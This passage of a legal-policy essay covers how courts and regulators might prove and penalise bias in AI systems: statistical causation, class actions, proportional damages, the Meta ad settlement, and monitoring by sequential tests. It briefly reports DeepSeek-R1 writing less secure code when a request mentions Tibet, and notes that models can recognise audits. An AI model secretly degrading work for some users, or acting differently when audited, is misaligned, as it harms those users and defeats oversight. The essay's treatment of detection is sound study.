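Enoch and colleagues don't think this alone justifies rejecting statistics. They ask readers to choose a legal system for their children, and argue for the one that convicts fewer innocent people, even if its evidence is less satisfying to philosophers. Their main argument is about incentives. If courts convict spectators because most of the crowd sneaked in, a spectator gains almost nothing by buying a ticket.

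Judges have been inconsistent about whether statistics can establish liability. In 1969 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia refused to hold a company liable merely because it supplied 75 to 80 per cent of the kind of tyre that had injured someone, according to Tortini's *Probabilism Case Law*, a list on a lawyer's blog. But in *Kaminsky v. Hertz* (1980), a Michigan appeals court ruled against Hertz over a yellow truck with its logo, on evidence that Hertz owned 90 per cent of such trucks. Courts that apply the doubled-risk rule also let juries rely on group rates, possibly because a cancer patient can't find a witness to what started her tumour, while someone hit by a bus might find one.

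### The pattern and the individual

These objections hardly affect a claim about the pattern itself, such as a regulator's demand that a developer fix its model. If DeepSeek-R1 wrote equally secure code for Tibet, a well-designed test would probably find no difference, so its findings are sensitive to the truth. The results also have the causal connection that Thomson wanted, because the model's behaviour produced them. The developer, unlike the honest spectator, can change the statistics by behaving better.

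The objections apply again when a court moves from the pattern to one programmer's file, because the statistics would be the same if the flaw in it had an ordinary cause. According to Judge Jack Weinstein, quoted in Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014), an agency may restrict a toxic substance despite a very low probability that it causes harm, but a court needs a probability above 50 per cent to award damages.

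The argument about incentives is weaker against an AI developer than against a spectator, because the developer controls the rate the court would rely on. Enoch and Fisher (2015), in *Sense and “Sensitivity”*, argue that whether statistics are admissible should depend on the type of misconduct alleged. On that approach, courts have good reason to let statistics count against a developer. But admitting them wouldn't be enough for the programmer, whose share is still only 30 per cent.

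### Presuming that each person was a victim

Discrimination law can avoid the 50 per cent threshold by shifting the burden of proof to the employer. In *Teamsters v. United States*, the case about long-distance truck drivers, the government proved a pattern of intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court held that this proof created a presumption in favour of each minority driver who had applied for one of the jobs, so the company had to show that it had rejected that driver for a lawful reason. The federal appeals court in New York confirmed in *Robinson v. Metro-North Commuter R.R.* (2001) that the employer bears the burden of persuasion at this stage. It described a similar rule for disparate impact claims, in which each class member must first show that the practice affected them.

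The presumption makes sense because the employer's discrimination created the uncertainty, and the employer usually has the records that could resolve it. Suppose an employer's model rejects 272 of every 1,000 Black applicants and would have rejected 190 without the skew. All 272 start with the presumption in their favour.

The employer might reply that each rejected applicant had a 70 per cent chance of being rejected anyway. If courts accepted this, the presumption would be worthless whenever the attributable share was below half. A court that won't let claimants win on statistics alone should be equally reluctant to let the employer do so. It should require the employer to rebut the presumption with a fact about the particular applicant, such as a missing licence.

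Sometimes there are more victims than jobs. In *Dougherty v. Barry* (1989), eight firefighters in Washington had a claim to two promotions. The federal appeals court held that the trial judge should have divided the value of two promotions among them instead of awarding each full back pay.

The programmer can't use this presumption in an ordinary claim, because it is part of discrimination law. It can also be harsh on employers, since one that can't rebut any of the claims would have to pay 272 people even though it harmed only 82.

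### Using a sample for everyone

Workers at a Tyson Foods pork plant in Iowa wanted overtime pay for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson hadn't recorded that time, so an expert analysed 744 videotaped observations and estimated an average of 18 minutes a day in two departments and 21.25 in a third. A second expert added these averages to each worker's recorded hours to find out who had worked more than 40 hours a week. The jury awarded $2.9 million, and the Supreme Court upheld the award by six votes to two in *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo* (2016). Justice Kennedy reasoned that a class can rely on a sample if each member could have relied on it in a separate lawsuit. These workers could have done so because they did similar work at the same plant and Tyson had failed to keep proper records.

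Justice Thomas (2016) dissented because the time workers took varied so much. The study estimated that one task took an average of 6.4 minutes, but a worker testified that it took him about two. Even using the experts' averages, 212 of the 3,344 workers had no claim, and another 282 would have had none if the averages were slightly too high.

The majority's reasoning helps most when a skew harms everyone a little. If a pricing tool overcharges every customer by roughly 3 per cent and the company has failed to keep the records that the law requires, a sample of transactions could serve as evidence of each customer's loss. The reasoning helps much less with flawed code. Every Tyson worker spent some time dressing, but the Tibet phrase caused the flaws in only 82 of the 272 flawed files and had no effect on the other 190. A sample can establish that 30 per cent share, but it can't show a higher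 chance than that that the phrase caused the flaws in any particular programmer's file.

Akin Gump's *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016) notes that the Supreme Court's decision in that case left open how to prevent uninjured class members from receiving money. The Court later held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that every class member needs a concrete injury to recover damages in federal court.

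*Wal-Mart v. Dukes* limits the use of samples further. About 1.5 million women had sued over pay and promotion decisions by local managers. The lower court planned to examine a sample of their claims, work out what percentage were valid and the average back pay owed, and multiply to get an award for the whole class. The justices unanimously rejected this "Trial by Formula". Faegre Drinker (2011), a law firm, explains that Wal-Mart was entitled to a separate decision on each woman's back pay, and a class action couldn't take away its right to defend individual claims. Kennedy added in *Tyson Foods* that none of the women could have won alone by describing how other managers had treated other women.

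Applicants screened by the same model have more in common than those women did, but the employer could still insist on answering each claim for back pay separately.

### Paying in proportion to probability

In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the Massachusetts court that had ruled against Betty Smith accepted partial damages in medical cases. A doctor had failed to detect stomach cancer in a patient who still had a 37.5 per cent chance of survival. The patient's family couldn't prove that he would probably have lived, but they received 37.5 per cent of the damages for his death. Many US states recognise such claims for *loss of chance*, but English law doesn't recognise them in medical negligence cases. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a late diagnosis had cut a man's chance of surviving for ten years from 42 to 25 per cent, and the House of Lords awarded him nothing for the lost chance.

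*Probabilistic Tort Law* (Pressman, 2026) proposes extending partial damages to all tort cases, which are claims over civil wrongs such as negligence. The strongest argument for doing so concerns defendants that repeat the same wrong, the subject of *Probabilistic Recoveries, Restitution, and Recurring Wrongs* (Levmore, 1990). If the probability of causation varies from case to case, a defendant will escape some claims and overpay on others. But if it is always 30 per cent, the defendant never pays, however many people it harms, a pattern scholars call "recurring misses". A skewed model can easily produce this pattern, because it may add a similar risk to every user's case.

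Suppose each flawed file costs its recipient $10,000. The table shows what a developer would pay per 1,000 files under different rules. The second column uses the actual rates. The third is calculated as if the skew had raised the rate of flawed code from 19 to 47.5 per cent, which would make the attributable share 60 per cent.

| Rule | 30 per cent share | 60 per cent share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule, if the court accepts bare statistics | $0 | $4.75 million |
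| The same rule with a *Tyson Foods* sample | $0 | $4.75 million |
| *Teamsters* presumption, if the company can't rebut it | $2.72 million | $4.75 million |
| The formula rejected in *Wal-Mart* | $0.82 million | $2.85 million |
| Payment in proportion to probability | $0.82 million | $2.85 million |
| **Harm that the skew actually caused** | **$0.82 million** | **$2.85 million** |

Proportional payment makes the developer pay the right total but distributes the money badly. Each of the 272 programmers would get about $3,015. The 82 harmed by the skew would recover less than a third of their losses, while the other 190 would be paid for flaws that the skew didn't cause.

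Fischer (1993), in *Proportional Liability*, argues that proportional liability can also give defendants the wrong incentives, because the probability that a defendant caused a harm depends on what other people do. He imagines someone who negligently leaves a land mine in a road, with an 80 per cent chance of killing a motorist. If a death costs $1 million, the law gives that person a reason to spend up to $800,000 to prevent it. If nine other people leave identical mines on the same road, each is responsible for only a tenth of the probable damage, so the incentive falls to $100,000, even though each mine is as dangerous as before.

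This objection is weaker when a skew adds to harm that would have happened anyway. An extra 8.2 points would mean 82 more flawed files and a proportional payment of $820,000, whether DeepSeek-R1's ordinary rate of flawed code was 5 per cent or 40. Here the all-or-nothing rule creates the bad incentive, because the developer could escape liability for the skew by making its model write worse code for everyone. With an ordinary rate of 5 per cent, the skew would account for 62 per cent of the flawed files, and the developer could owe damages for all of them. With a rate of 40 per cent, the skew would account for 17 per cent, and the developer would owe nothing.

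Fischer's problem could still arise in hiring. If an applicant has to pass two biased screening tools, each company can argue that the other's tool would have rejected her anyway. Each company would then pay less the more biased the other's tool was.

Gentry (2022) argues in *Damned Causation* that loss of chance makes courts' misunderstanding of probability worse. With the GPT-3.5-turbo figures, for example, paying rejected applicants 21 per cent of their losses would be too little if the name changed 40 per cent of the decisions.

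Judge Richard Posner supported proportional damages in *Doll v. Brown* (1996), an employment discrimination case. But according to the National Academies, courts hadn't adopted them in toxic substance cases as of 2011. The programmer would probably struggle to persuade a court to be the first to award them.

Under EU law, job applicants can receive compensation for sex discrimination even if a fair process would also have rejected them. In *Draehmpaehl v Urania* (1997), the Court of Justice held that a country may cap compensation for these applicants at three months' salary, but the employer has to prove that they wouldn't have got the job anyway.

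### Running one person's case again

These rules are for cases where no one knows what would have happened to a particular person. Arguably, AI sometimes makes individual proof possible where it used to be impossible, because an expert can rerun a preserved model with the name changed.

Suppose a model always gives the same text the same score, and an employer rejects everyone who scores below 80. A Black applicant scores 78. An expert reruns her application under 50 names common among white Americans, and it scores at least 81 every time. This is strong evidence that her name caused the rejection. It also passes the sensitivity test, because the score would have stayed at 78 if the name had made no difference. The group's attributable share no longer matters, because she can show that her name changed her own result even if names changed only 5 per cent of all rejections.

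Testing each application this way could also provide the individual decisions required in Wal-Mart. Holding 1.5 million hearings would have been impractical, but running 15,000 applications 200 times each takes only three million requests, which would cost $3,000 at a tenth of a cent per request. The court would need a strict threshold, because even if the name made no difference to anyone, about 750 of the 15,000 applicants would show a significant difference at the 5 per cent level by chance.

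If a model answers partly at random, repeated runs can show an applicant's own attributable share instead of the group's. If the model rejects her in 60 of 100 runs under her own name and 20 of 100 under other names, her share is 40 / 60, or 67 per cent, which is enough to prove her case if the court accepts this kind of proof. The applicant in the earlier example, whom the model rejected in 46 runs under her own name and 40 under another, has a share of only 13 per cent.

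Saved records could resolve even that case when the model gives a one-word answer. Suppose the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and rejects the applicant if the number is below the model's probability of rejection. That probability is 0.46 under her own name and 0.40 under another. If the number was 0.43, she was rejected because of her name. If it was 0.25, she would have been rejected under either name. But few employers are likely to have kept the number.

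This method wouldn't work well for a long computer program, because one early change affects everything the model writes afterwards. The programmer in Lhasa could still send her request many times with and without the word "Tibet". If the word has a large effect on her task, her own share might exceed 50 per cent.

Like a paired audit of names, this method misses proxies such as career gaps. To catch them, the expert would have to guess what a woman's work history would have been if she were a man. In a disparate impact claim, the expert can instead change the employer's practice. If the employer's prompt included an instruction to mark down career gaps, the expert can delete it and score the application again. If the model learned the penalty in training, the result depends on which replacement model the court chooses.

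Even a clear result may not settle how much the employer owes. If the employer interviews only the ten highest-scoring applicants, the expert has to rescore everyone who applied, because removing the skew may move other applicants up the ranking too. An applicant who would have passed the screen might still have failed the interview. If one in ten people who pass the screen gets the job, she has lost a one-in-ten chance, and the court has to consider partial damages again.

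The method cannot work if the developer has retired the model and kept no copy, or if the employer has lost the application or the prompt. The duties to preserve them have gaps. *Tyson Foods* suggests a fair response when the company had a duty to keep the missing records. Claimants could rely on tests of the closest surviving version of the model, and the company could try to show that the original behaved differently.

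The *Teamsters* presumption would give employers a further reason to preserve their models. Once a claimant had proved the pattern, an employer could defeat an individual claim by rerunning that person's application and showing that the model would have rejected it under any name. If the model gave consistent answers, an employer that had a 30 per cent share and had kept everything could pay only the people whose rejections depended on the name, while one that had deleted the model might have to pay all 272.

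## Thresholds and monitoring set by regulators

Rerunning an applicant's case helps only after somebody has sued. A regulator can act earlier by requiring companies to measure their systems regularly, setting a limit on the skew in advance, and intervening when a company exceeds it. Few rules do all three. In the US, the most precise limits came from a settlement rather than a statute.

### Meta's housing advertisements

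In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, which owns Facebook, under the Fair Housing Act. Advertisers on Facebook choose an audience, but Meta's algorithms determine which members of that audience see the ad. The department alleged that these algorithms relied partly on race, sex and other protected traits. The court approved a settlement six days later. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum according to the department's web page on the case. The penalty equalled about half a minute of Meta's revenue that year. Meta also agreed to build a system to narrow the demographic gap between the people who could see a housing ad and those who did.

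The settlement calls this gap the *variance*:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of eligible audience − share of actual audience|.

Meta calculates both shares from *impressions*, counting one each time an ad is shown to a user. If women make up half of the eligible audience but receive 60 per cent of an ad's impressions, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10 per cent. Meta estimates users' race from their surnames and zip codes.

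The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* announced the targets in January 2023. The targets limit how many ads may have a large variance. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked whether Meta met them, and the table gives its results for May to August 2024 for ads with more than 1,000 impressions (*VRS Compliance Metrics Verification*, 2024).

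| Limit on variance | Share of ads that must comply | Share that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but the match offers limited reassurance. Meta proposed and paid the firm, with the department's consent, and supplied the totals from which Guidehouse calculated its figures. Guidehouse tested Meta's procedure on artificial data but couldn't check the underlying counts independently.

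Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system by buying ads. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once without the label. They used ads for other things, including a hair product and golf, to avoid breaking Meta's rules on real housing ads. In all 18 comparisons, the racial variance was above 10 per cent without the system and below 10 per cent with it. In 15 of them, the system kept the variance below 5 per cent. The researchers had to estimate the eligible audience from the ads that ran with the system on, which probably made the system look somewhat better than it was.

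But with the system on, ads reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12 per cent. In four of six comparisons using the hair product ad, both groups saw the ad less. This is *levelling down*, in which a company narrows a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other.

Imana and colleagues also found two ways Meta could meet the targets while helping few people. Showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman gives a variance of zero, because the settlement counts impressions instead of people. The settlement also counts every ad equally, however many people see it, so Meta could leave its biggest ads uncorrected. It allows 19 per cent of ads to exceed the 10 per cent limit for race, and in a sample of political ads, the largest 19 per cent received 79 per cent of all impressions. There is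 no evidence that Meta did either.

Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, without the binding targets. When the researchers labelled the hair product ad as a job or credit ad, its racial variance stayed above 10 per cent. They tested only one ad this way, but the result suggests that the numerical limit mattered.

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless the parties extended it, Meta no longer has to meet the targets. The Fair Housing Act still applies to its ads, but a new claimant would have to prove a violation from the beginning.

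### Audits without a limit

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and to publish a summary. The summary must give each group's *impact ratio*, which is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it would allow an employer to keep using a tool with a published ratio of 0.3. Other discrimination laws still apply, and the published ratio might help a claimant get past the pleading stage. The audits cover race and sex but not age, so they would not detect the age disparity that Derek Mobley alleges.

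Few employers seem to have published anything. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The other employers haven't necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and each employer decides whether its tool does. An employer that gets a bad ratio therefore has a strong incentive to decide that the law doesn't apply.

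Enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the city's consumer agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Fines start at $500, which is probably less than the cost of the bias audit the law requires.

New Jersey and California have instead brought AI under their general discrimination rules. A New Jersey rule in force since December 2025 confirms that disparate impact liability covers automated hiring tools. California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, let a court consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. Neither state sets a numerical limit on how much outcomes may differ between groups.

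California's separate privacy rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that businesses must generally let people opt out of such decisions or appeal to a human. The rules make an exception for a tool that only assesses whether applicants can do the job, if it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer that wants to rely on this exception has good reason to test its tool.

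### Colorado's unfinished rules

Colorado came closest to a general numerical rule. A 2021 statute bans insurers from using outside data and algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate. In 2023 the state's insurance regulator drafted a test for life insurers, set out in the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*. Each year an insurer would estimate its applicants' race from their names and addresses, and then compare approval rates in three steps:

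1. If the difference between a minority group and white applicants isn't statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, the insurer can stop.
2. If the difference is significant but smaller than five percentage points, it can also stop.
3. Otherwise, it must find out which variables contribute to the difference and correct the problem.

The first two steps sensibly consider both the statistical significance and the size of a gap, although small insurers could pass because they have too little data. If an insurer has 200 Black and 1,000 white applicants and approves about 80 per cent of them, the test would miss a true gap of six percentage points in approval rates about half the time.

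The third step is much too strict. The insurer would fit one statistical model without race and another with it. If the weight on any outside data source, such as a credit score, differed between the two models, the draft would treat that source as unfairly discriminatory. But adding race changes the weight on almost any variable correlated with race, at least slightly. The draft sets no minimum for this change, so an insurer that reached the third step would probably have to correct nearly every outside source it used.

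Colorado never adopted the draft. In October 2025, the Colorado Division of Insurance excused life insurers from describing their tests in the reports due in 2024 and 2025, but said it expected descriptions after that (*Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004*, 2025). In June 2026, the Division reissued the bulletin and removed the deadline. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, life, car and health insurers don't have to describe any tests until the state adopts testing rules, but they must still follow the state's rules on governance and risk management.

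Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's broader 2024 AI Act on 14 May 2026, weeks before the Act was due to take effect. The new law applies from 1 January 2027. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that it drops the requirement to assess a system's impact. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), companies must tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them, such as one on a job or a loan. People who receive an unfavourable decision can ask for a human review. Companies must also keep records for three years, which may include the version of the system they used. These records would help a claimant trace a skew in the system's decisions, but the law doesn't require anyone to check for one.

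The new law treats insurers as meeting its duties in their insurance business if they are subject to the 2021 insurance statute, even though the testing rules under that statute don't exist yet.

The new law may change again before it has much effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. The attorney general must also finish the detailed rules by 1 January. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks for at least another year on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The attorney general has promised only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

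### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act imposes more duties than any of these American rules, but the most relevant ones haven't taken effect. Developers of "high-risk" systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, will have to examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, take steps to correct them, and monitor the systems after selling them. Deployers will also have to monitor the systems and keep their logs for at least six months. For a large company, the maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

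These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The Act sets no limit on how large a skew may be, so any limit would have to come from technical standards or later guidance.

### Why a flag isn't proof

If a regulator set a limit and tested many systems against it, it would flag a lot of innocent companies. Suppose it tests 1,000 systems, of which 50 are skewed and 950 are fair, using a test with 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level. It would flag about 40 skewed systems (80 per cent of 50) and about 48 fair ones (5 per cent of 950), so more than half of the flagged systems would be fair.

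The proportion of flags that are correct depends on how common skews are. If 500 of the 1,000 systems were skewed, the same test would produce 400 correct flags and 25 false ones. A regulator usually doesn't know beforehand how many systems are skewed, so it can't tell from the 5 per cent level how far to trust a flag.

A second test of an AI system is often easy to run. If the regulator tests the 88 flagged systems again on new cases, about 32 of the skewed systems and two or three of the fair ones will fail again. About 93 per cent of the remaining flags are then correct. The regulator has now missed 18 of the 50 skewed systems, but a larger second test would miss fewer. The second test must also correct any design flaws in the first, such as using the wrong baseline or always listing one group first, or it will repeat the same error.

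Regular monitoring creates the same problem for a single company. If a fair system faces an independent test at the 5 per cent level every quarter for five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Dividing the 5 per cent level by 20 fixes this but makes each test less sensitive. A skew that the original test would detect 80 per cent of the time now has only a 41 per cent chance of being detected in any one quarter. That may be acceptable if the skew persists, because the chance of detecting it within a year is still about 88 per cent.

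### Tests that allow constant checking

A company with a live dashboard might check its figures after every decision instead of every quarter. Repeating an ordinary significance test this often produces far too many false alarms. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* that someone who tests a growing set of data 20 times at the 5 per cent level has about a 25 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the testing continues forever, a false alarm is certain.

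*Sequential tests* avoid this because they account for repeated looks at the data from the start. In one kind, the monitor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets on a model's decisions. It gives the model pairs of résumés that are identical except that one has a Black-coded name and the other a white-coded name. Each time the model accepts only one résumé in a pair, the monitor bets a fifth of its money that the accepted one has the white-coded name. A dollar becomes $1.20 if the bet is right and $0.80 if it is wrong.

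If the model is fair, each bet is like a bet on a coin toss, and the monitor can't expect to make money. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20 in a fair game is at most one in 20. The monitor can therefore check its balance after every pair and raise an alarm if it reaches $20, with at most a 5 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) develops this approach for AI systems.

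GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest hiring model that Gao and colleagues tested, favoured the white-coded name in 68 per cent of the pairs where its answers differed. At that rate, the balance would typically reach $20 after about 56 such pairs, or about 960 pairs in total. An ordinary test needs a similar number, 1,000 pairs, for 80 per cent power, but the monitor has to choose that number in advance. To catch a skew in either direction, the monitor can bet 50 cents on each side, which raises the typical requirement to about 1,200 pairs.

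A simple betting test is slow to detect a skew that begins late. If a model is fair for the first 200 pairs in which its answers differ, the balance will typically have fallen from one dollar to about two cents. Detecting a skew as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's would then take about 132 more such pairs instead of 56. The monitor should therefore restart the test with a new dollar whenever the developer updates the model. Each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so the monitor should also raise the target if updates are frequent.

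Drug regulators already have experience with this kind of monitoring. *Active Surveillance for Adverse Events* (Yih et al., 2011) describes a US programme that ran sequential tests on vaccine records. Some alarms came from coding errors or poor comparison groups. Another helped show that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox caused more seizures from fever than separate injections. The researchers investigated each alarm before drawing a conclusion, and an AI regulator should do the same.

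### From a flag to a penalty

The regulator's response should depend on how much it knows and how much a mistake would cost. It could proceed in three stages.

A flag should oblige the company to explain the result within a fixed time. The company might show that the test was faulty, that the baseline was wrong or that it has a good reason for the practice that causes the gap. It shouldn't have to explain how the model produces the gap, since often nobody knows. Answering takes a fair company relatively little work, so regulators can reasonably require it even when more than half of the flags are false.

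If the skew appears again in a new test and the company can't justify it, the regulator should order the company to correct it by a set date. It shouldn't fine the company yet, because many skews arise without anyone intending or noticing them.

The regulator penalises the company if it knows about the skew and doesn't correct it. By then the regulator doesn't have to infer fault from statistics, because it can point to the date of its order and the company's failure to comply. The penalty should grow with the number of people the system has affected since that date. Otherwise, a large company could treat it as a minor cost, as Meta could have treated a penalty of $115,054.

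These stages would be too slow for some systems. If a symptom-checking app appears to tell women having heart attacks to stay home, the regulator should be able to suspend that feature after the first credible flag and investigate afterwards.

### Gaming and over-correction

A company facing penalties will try to improve whatever the regulator measures, so the choice of measure matters, as the Meta settlement shows. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, Ebadolahi (2025) recommends counting the people an ad reaches, covering small ads as well as large ones, banning levelling down, and giving outside auditors the data they need. Hiring software needs similar safeguards. A regulator could count applicants instead of employers, and check that a company hasn't closed a gap just by rejecting more people from the favoured group.

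Models can often recognise an audit, so the regulator should also hide its test cases among realistic ones, change the tests often and compare the results with the company's logs of real decisions. The company would have to explain any large difference.

Over-correction is harder to prevent, partly because flagged results tend to exaggerate the skew. Suppose a model's true gap is one percentage point and the test's standard deviation is half a point. The test flags the model only if the measured gap is at least 0.98 points, which happens mainly when chance has made the gap look bigger. Flagged gaps therefore average about 1.4 points. A company that adjusts its model by the measured amount will, on average, create a gap of about 0.4 points in the other direction.

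The remedy is to estimate the gap again on new cases before correcting it, and once more afterwards. The limit should also apply to bias in either direction. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured Black-coded names, and a rule covering only bias against Black applicants would have missed them. Companies should correct the cause where they can, for example by hiding names or removing an irrelevant requirement.

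### Safe harbours for companies that look

Punishing companies only for skews they know about gives them a reason not to test. The simplest answer is to require regular tests and treat a company that skips them as knowing what they would have shown. British public bodies already have a duty of this kind. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that a police force had breached its equality duty because it never properly checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex, even though nobody had proved that it was. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court said this didn't excuse the force.

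Where testing is voluntary, a *safe harbour* can encourage it by protecting companies that test and act on the results. Congress created one for lenders in 1996. If a lender tests its own compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and finds a likely violation, the government and private claimants can't obtain the results, provided the lender takes appropriate corrective action. The lender loses the protection if it uses the results to defend itself. The Fair Housing Act has a similar rule for home loans.

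This protection covers only tests that create new information, such as sending in people who pose as borrowers. It doesn't cover an analysis of existing loan files. A paired audit of a lending model would probably qualify, but a comparison of real applicants' approval rates wouldn't, even though only the comparison can detect proxies.

Attorney-client privilege, which protected Workday's bias tests, is a worse way to encourage testing because it doesn't require the company to correct anything. Colorado's new law generally gives companies 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general sues, but it has a different weakness, which is that the attorney general can skip this step if the violation was knowing or repeated. Crenshaw wants "knowing" and "repeated" to mean systemic or uncorrected failures, which would be sensible for a company that finds a problem itself and promptly fixes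 it. The 60 days apply to the new law's own duties, such as giving notice, and don't protect anyone from a discrimination claim.

A safe harbour for AI should require the company to correct a skew within a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, and to confirm the correction with a new test. In return, the regulator wouldn't penalise the company for the period before it found the skew, and claimants couldn't obtain its test report. The company would still have to preserve the model and logs and let claimants run their own tests on them. People the skew had already harmed could then bring the same claims as if the company had never tested for it.
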